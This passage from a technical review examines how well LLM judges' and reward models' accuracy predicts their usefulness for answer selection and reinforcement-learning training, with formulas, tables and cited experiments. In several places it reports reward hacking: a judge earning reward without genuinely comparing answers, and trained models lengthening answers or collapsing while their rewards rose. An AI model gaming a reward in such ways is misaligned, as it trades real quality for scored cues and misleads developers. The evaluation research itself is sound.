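### Whether the reasons matter if the choice is right

When a judge is used to select an answer, one could argue that only the choice matters, because users see the chosen answer but not the judge's reasons. A judge that picks correctly because of the emoji then serves them as well as one that counts the characters. Some cues are also useful in themselves. In Schumann and Riezler's same-answer test, short solutions were sounder than long ones, so software with no better evidence would have been right to prefer them.

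This is a good reply as long as the candidates in use resemble those in the test. A cue can stop working when another model writes the answers or when a model trained to score well learns to produce the cue, and both happen routinely.

Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a judge's reasons affect how well its accuracy carries over to other tests. They trained two judges from the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They rewarded one for choosing the answer experts preferred. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts'. The two judges became about equally good at choosing during training, but performed differently on other benchmarks.

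| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, all subjects | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| JudgeBench, all subjects | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| JudgeBench, maths | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| JudgeBench, code | 76.2% | 95.2% |

JudgeBench is a set of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. The judge that also learned from reasons did better overall on both benchmarks. It improved most in code and did not improve in maths.

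Training on choices alone also made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on the main dataset fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, while training on both choices and reasons raised it to 0.37. With choice-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had apparently learned to earn the reward without comparing the answers carefully.

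The experiment doesn't fully rebut the reply, because the second judge had more information to learn from as well as a stricter goal, and its advantage might come from that information rather than from better reasons. Still, two judges that performed alike on the training task differed by more than six points on JudgeBench. So when two judges have similar accuracy, it is sensible to choose between them by comparing their reasons, especially if the candidates will change. If a developer has labelled candidates from the intended use, accuracy on those is better evidence than any comparison of reasons.

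### Controls to include

Each control below deals with a particular shortcut, so a tester needs several of them.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Hide the question | Success based only on clues in the candidates |
| Include a perfect solution to a slightly different question | Approval of any sound solution, whatever the question |
| Show the candidates together and then one at a time | Success based on which candidate stands out or blends in |
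| Rank the candidates by length alone and by amount of formatting alone | A test set that a trivial rule can pass |
| Give correct and flawed answers in the same range of styles | Credit for a preference about style |
| Paraphrase and reformat every candidate | Dependence on particular wording or layout |
| Damage one step of a correct solution and leave the rest alone | Credit for fluent text with broken logic |
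| Include an answer that makes no claims | A high score for avoiding mistakes by saying nothing |
| Use candidates with the same final answer | Success from solving the problem and comparing results |
| Shuffle the order of the candidates | A preference for a position in the list |
| Write new questions | Recall of a published test set |

Hiding the question, shuffling the candidates and ranking them by length need no new labels, so there is little reason to leave these tests out. Paraphrased and damaged solutions need their labels checked.

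With the question hidden, a scorer can legitimately beat chance if the errors are visible in the solutions, as they are in candidates B and C, so the result needs a standard of comparison. The tester can get one by giving the same test, without the questions, to a few people who know the subject. If they pick the correct answer 60% of the time, a scorer that also gets 60% may just be relying on those visible errors. If they do no better than chance, the scorer is probably using a clue that the tester should remove.

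## Whether accuracy predicts a scorer's usefulness

Developers who measure a scorer's accuracy usually plan to use the scorer to select answers or to train a model on its scores. Accuracy is a good predictor of how well selection will work, but a much weaker predictor of how well training will work.

### What a wrong choice costs

If every candidate set contains a correct answer, a scorer's accuracy is also the success rate of selecting answers with it. A scorer with accuracy A therefore has a success rate exactly 1 − A below that of a perfect scorer, which is 25 percentage points when accuracy is 75%.

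Landesberg instead measures how much of the possible improvement over random choice a scorer achieves. When one of k answers is correct, this share equals the accuracy corrected for guessing. For example, a scorer with 75% accuracy on sets of four achieves two thirds of the possible improvement.

It is uncertain how well a scorer's test accuracy predicts its performance on new candidates. In use, the questions are different, the answers come from other models, and the sets are often larger. Some sets contain no correct answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits the success rate into two factors: the chance that at least one candidate is correct, and the chance that the scorer picks a correct one if there is one. If eight samples include a correct answer on 60% of questions, and the scorer picks a correct one on 75% of those, users get a correct answer 45% of the time. A choice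 test estimates the 75%, provided the new sets resemble the test sets.

For accuracy to predict usefulness, the scorer must also choose between answers the same way in use as it did in the test. When Landesberg's judge rated answers separately, 67% of pairs tied. In a trial with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%.

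### Selecting from sixteen answers

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether accuracy predicts usefulness. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests covering maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked its highest-scoring answer to every prompt, and the team marked only those picks. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Shared questions are unlikely to explain the link, since RewardBench 2's prompts don't overlap with those in common tests.

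A correlation of 0.87 is high, but the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the reward model with the higher benchmark score is also the better selector in 84% of random pairs. For two reward models only a quarter of a standard deviation apart on the benchmark, the figure drops to 62%. The benchmark is therefore much better at ruling out poor reward models than at choosing among the top few. All the answers came from a single small model, so the experiment doesn't show how the ranking would change with a stronger one.

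Accuracy predicts usefulness better when the benchmark and the task cover the same subject. Scores on the benchmark's maths domain were especially good predictors of how well a scorer selected answers on maths and coding tests. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* similarly found in 2024 that a reward model's accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with how well it selected maths answers, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. For a developer who needs a maths scorer, the maths score is therefore a better guide than the average.

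### Why more candidates stop helping

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but it also gives the scorer more chances to pick a wrong one. The effect is easiest to calculate for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. The verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and the software returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Each sample is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability

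s = tp + f(1 − p).

A share tp/s of accepted answers is correct. With N independent samples, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^N, so Iyengar's formula for the success rate is

S_N = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches tp/(tp + f(1 − p)). For p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

| Samples | At least one is correct | Software returns a correct answer |
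|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% |

A verifier hurts performance when there is only one sample, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other answer to choose. Iyengar found that filtering a software-engineering agent's single attempts through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

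In the example, wrongly accepted answers lower the ceiling more than wrongly rejected ones. Halving f raises the ceiling to 82%, while raising t to 100% brings it only to 71%. The difficulty of the question has an even larger effect. If the model gets a question right 2% of the time, the same verifier has a ceiling of 16%, because nearly all the answers it checks are wrong.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the loss from imperfect verification in terms of t − f, a standard measure of a yes-or-no test known as Youden's index. Rearranging their result for unlimited sampling gives

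ceiling = p + p(1 − p)(t − f)/s.

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate adds nothing to p, however many samples it checks.

Real verifiers can be far worse than the one in the example. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so it was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the errors overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised the success rate with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

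Software that uses a reward model usually returns the answer with the highest score instead of applying an accept-or-reject rule. The ceiling then depends on what fraction of the highest scores go to correct answers. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a judge gives a 10 out of 10 to half of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones. With enough samples, the software will return an answer rated 10, and 0.10/(0.10 + 0.016), or 86%, of those are correct. If 5% of the wrong answers got a 10, the ceiling would be 71%.

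A small choice test can miss the rare cases where a scorer rates a wrong answer 10. If this happens to 2% of wrong answers, only 6% of sets with three flawed candidates would contain one. Among 64 samples, about 51 of them wrong, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The rates also change with the model that writes the answers. Iyengar checked the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the trend held across 17 models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A stronger model's wrong programs come closer to working, so developers should measure a verifier's rates again whenever they change the model.

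A scorer that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the best combined score from many judges and reward models succeeded on 86% to 93% of problems, while picking by judge verdicts succeeded on about 81%. On GPQA, the combined score succeeded on only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

### Seventeen training runs

Training is harder to predict than selection, because the model adapts to the scorer. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 also predicts training results. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then averaged each trained model's results on nine tests.

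The starting model averaged 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same kind of preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low scores on RewardBench 2 tended to produce weaker results. Among higher-scoring reward models, the score hardly mattered, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained models to about the level of the DPO model. The team reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a run that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

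The reward model's origin mattered more than its benchmark score. Training worked much worse when the reward model and the trained model had different starting points, even closely related ones. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the same base model, yet reward models built on the Llama version, including some with top benchmark scores, often failed to improve the Tulu one. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

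In these experiments, scores on other benchmarks also correlated well with a scorer's usefulness for selection but poorly with its usefulness for training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognise answers suited to a particular user. It reports a closer link to both uses than other benchmarks, possibly because its test is closer to its intended use.

### Equal accuracy, different results

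*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gave an early warning that accuracy might not be enough to predict a scorer's usefulness. The researchers trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each model as the true standard and measured how well the other nine served as substitutes. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and at 0.64 with those of PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy could produce quite different results with either method.

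Under one simple assumption, this shouldn't happen. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Pairwise accuracy a then determines what share of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality:

real share = sin²(π(a − 1/2)).

The share is 35% at a pairwise accuracy of 70%, 65% at 80%, and 90% at 90%. Quality would always rise with the score, just more slowly. The paper's selection experiments didn't always fit this pattern. With one true standard, quality hardly fell even under strong selection, while with another it eventually fell for nearly all the substitutes. Those substitutes' errors must have included something more systematic than noise, such as a kind of bad answer that reliably scored well. An ordinary test may contain too few of those answers to affect accuracy.

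More recent models show the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that perform similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Each judge supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Neither benchmark accuracy nor the reward curve predicted the collapse.

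*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) concludes that a better RewardBench score does not necessarily lead to a better trained model, and that resistance to reward hacking matters more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on a chat benchmark mainly by making answers longer. Training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave about 3% higher accuracy on a maths contest.

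The most encouraging results come from maths. Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the performance of models optimised against the reward models, while scores on RewardBench's maths pairs show little or no correlation. In one experiment, they used reward models to select from growing numbers of answers by a maths model. True accuracy eventually fell, but it fell less with reward models that had higher RewardMATH scores. It fell quickly with Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which had done very well on RewardBench. This is good evidence for RewardMATH's design, but maths is a favourable case because its correct answers are clear-cut, and much of the improvement probably came from removing the length cue.

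### Why a perfect ranking can slow training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for training. Such a model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, because it ranks the best answer first regardless of the distances between scores. Those distances matter in training because the algorithm strengthens an answer according to how far its score exceeds the average.

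Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model of training in which the push on each answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

Here are two invented scorers and a model that gives one of three answers.

| Answer | Probability | Scorer V | Scorer W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Slightly flawed | 30% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
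| Badly flawed | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Both scorers pass the choice test on this question, but V puts all three answers in the right order, while W reverses the two flawed ones. V's average score, weighted by probability, is 0.507, so its push on the correct answer is 0.20 × (0.52 − 0.507) = 0.0026. W's average is 0.36, so its push is 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.36) = 0.108. Training would start to favour the correct answer about 40 times faster with W, although V ranks the answers better.

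Multiplying V's scores by 40 would solve the problem here, and developers often put reward models on a common scale. But most of a reward model's range can come from answers that the trained model almost never writes. If V also gave gibberish a score of −1, its overall range would look wide enough, but the scores of realistic answers would still be close together.

Razin and colleagues measure the bunching by reward variance, the variance of the scores among answers the model is likely to write. They prove that when this variance is low, the training time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold.

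To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained most of the reward models on preference pairs that came partly from the language model, and made one artificially by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy on the model's own answers |
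|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on its own answers, half on others | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The true scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| The true scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed scores improved the model's true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, even the uncompressed true scores improved it more slowly than one of the imperfect reward models. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

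These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. Training was also short, which favoured speed. With longer training, the less accurate reward models reached their limit sooner, and true quality sometimes began to fall. High variance may help a developer with a small training budget, but accuracy matters more the longer training runs.

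Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every language model. When Razin and colleagues paired several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance with every language model. The rewards it gave rose the most during training, but true quality did not rise as much because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

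### Mistakes that training tolerates

Shang and colleagues measured accuracy the same way as the choice test, where the preferred answer has to outscore all the others. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in quality, as judged by a separate reward model. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts and by the same standard as the quality gains, so a mismatch between the accuracy test and the training can't be the main explanation for the weak correlation.

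This is partly because some mistakes matter less than others. An answer's score has little effect if the model would almost never write that answer. Ranking a flawed answer above a better one also does little harm if the flawed answer scores below the model's average, because training still makes it less likely.

Some scorer mistakes can help a model learn. Suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the push on the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, and the push on the best one is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The model will therefore learn the mediocre answer first and can get stuck there for a very long time. A scorer that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

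The same thing can happen when a reward gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to meet two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work. Rewarding only fully correct answers can therefore be better for training, but only if the model already produces some.

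The researchers also tried a more lenient version of accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as a pass if every flawed answer scores below the model's average score. If the average is 6, a reward model that gives the correct answer 4 and a flawed one 5 still passes. This version usually predicted training results better, though the correlation remained weak. It makes less sense for questions with a single correct answer, because training on scores like 4 and 5 would make that answer less likely too.

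### How much loss an agreement statistic allows

Even for selection, a statistic calculated over a whole test may leave room for a large loss. Viola calculates the largest loss that could lie behind a reported statistic, whatever the scorer's errors look like. Loss here means the quality of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one, averaged over questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For K candidates and a pairwise accuracy of A (not choice-ranking accuracy, as earlier in this section), the bound is

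(1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2,

up to a maximum of 1. Each question has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and reversing one pair can be enough to replace the best candidate with a worthless one. In the worst case, the scorer makes just one such mistake on as many questions as possible.

| Pairwise accuracy | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| 99% | 6 points | 45 points | 100 points |
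| 99.9% | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 50 points |

The bound counts all pairs of candidates, including pairs of flawed answers of different quality. If one answer is correct and the rest are equally worthless, only the pairs that include the correct one matter. At 90% accuracy on those pairs, the largest possible loss on sets of four is 30 points instead of 60. A tester who reports choice-ranking accuracy on the sets needs neither bound, because it gives the exact loss.

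Viola also reanalysed published data in which reward models score 32 answers to each of about 500 questions. Neither the overall correlation between scores and correctness nor pairwise accuracy could rule out the largest possible loss in any of the 70 combinations of reward model and dataset. But pairwise accuracy predicted the actual losses well. Its typical rank correlation with them (Kendall's τ) was 0.86, which means that both measures put about 93% of pairs of reward models in the same order. For the overall correlation, τ was 0.64, or about 82% of pairs.

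These results are compatible because the bounds allow for the worst scorer that could have produced the statistic, while actual reward models make less damaging mistakes. In simulations with random errors, Viola reduced the errors to an eighth of their original size, and the largest loss consistent with the correlation rose from 31 to 180 times the actual loss. The bounds are useful for deciding whether a statistic proves that a scorer is safe to use, but they are poor estimates of the actual loss.

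The same distinction between the worst case and the average case applies to the correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and selection results. With 113 reward models to choose from, Viola's bound allows the model with the top benchmark score to be the worst selector whenever the correlation is below 0.987. But if benchmark scores and selection results are jointly normal, that model would on average provide 87% of the advantage that the best selector has over an average one.

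The reward-model comparison used the same answers to calculate both accuracy and loss, so it doesn't show how well accuracy carries over to new candidates. Viola found that changing the candidates can greatly change the loss, even when none are added. Using one robot simulator to choose among six control policies led to a loss of 1.7 points per task, but the loss rose to 14.2 points when Viola restricted each task to the two policies the simulator handled worst. For translation metrics, Viola calculated bounds on the loss from one year's data and compared them with the next year's losses. Bounds based on the size of the ranking errors held in 39 of 55 cases, and the looser bounds based on correlation held in 53.
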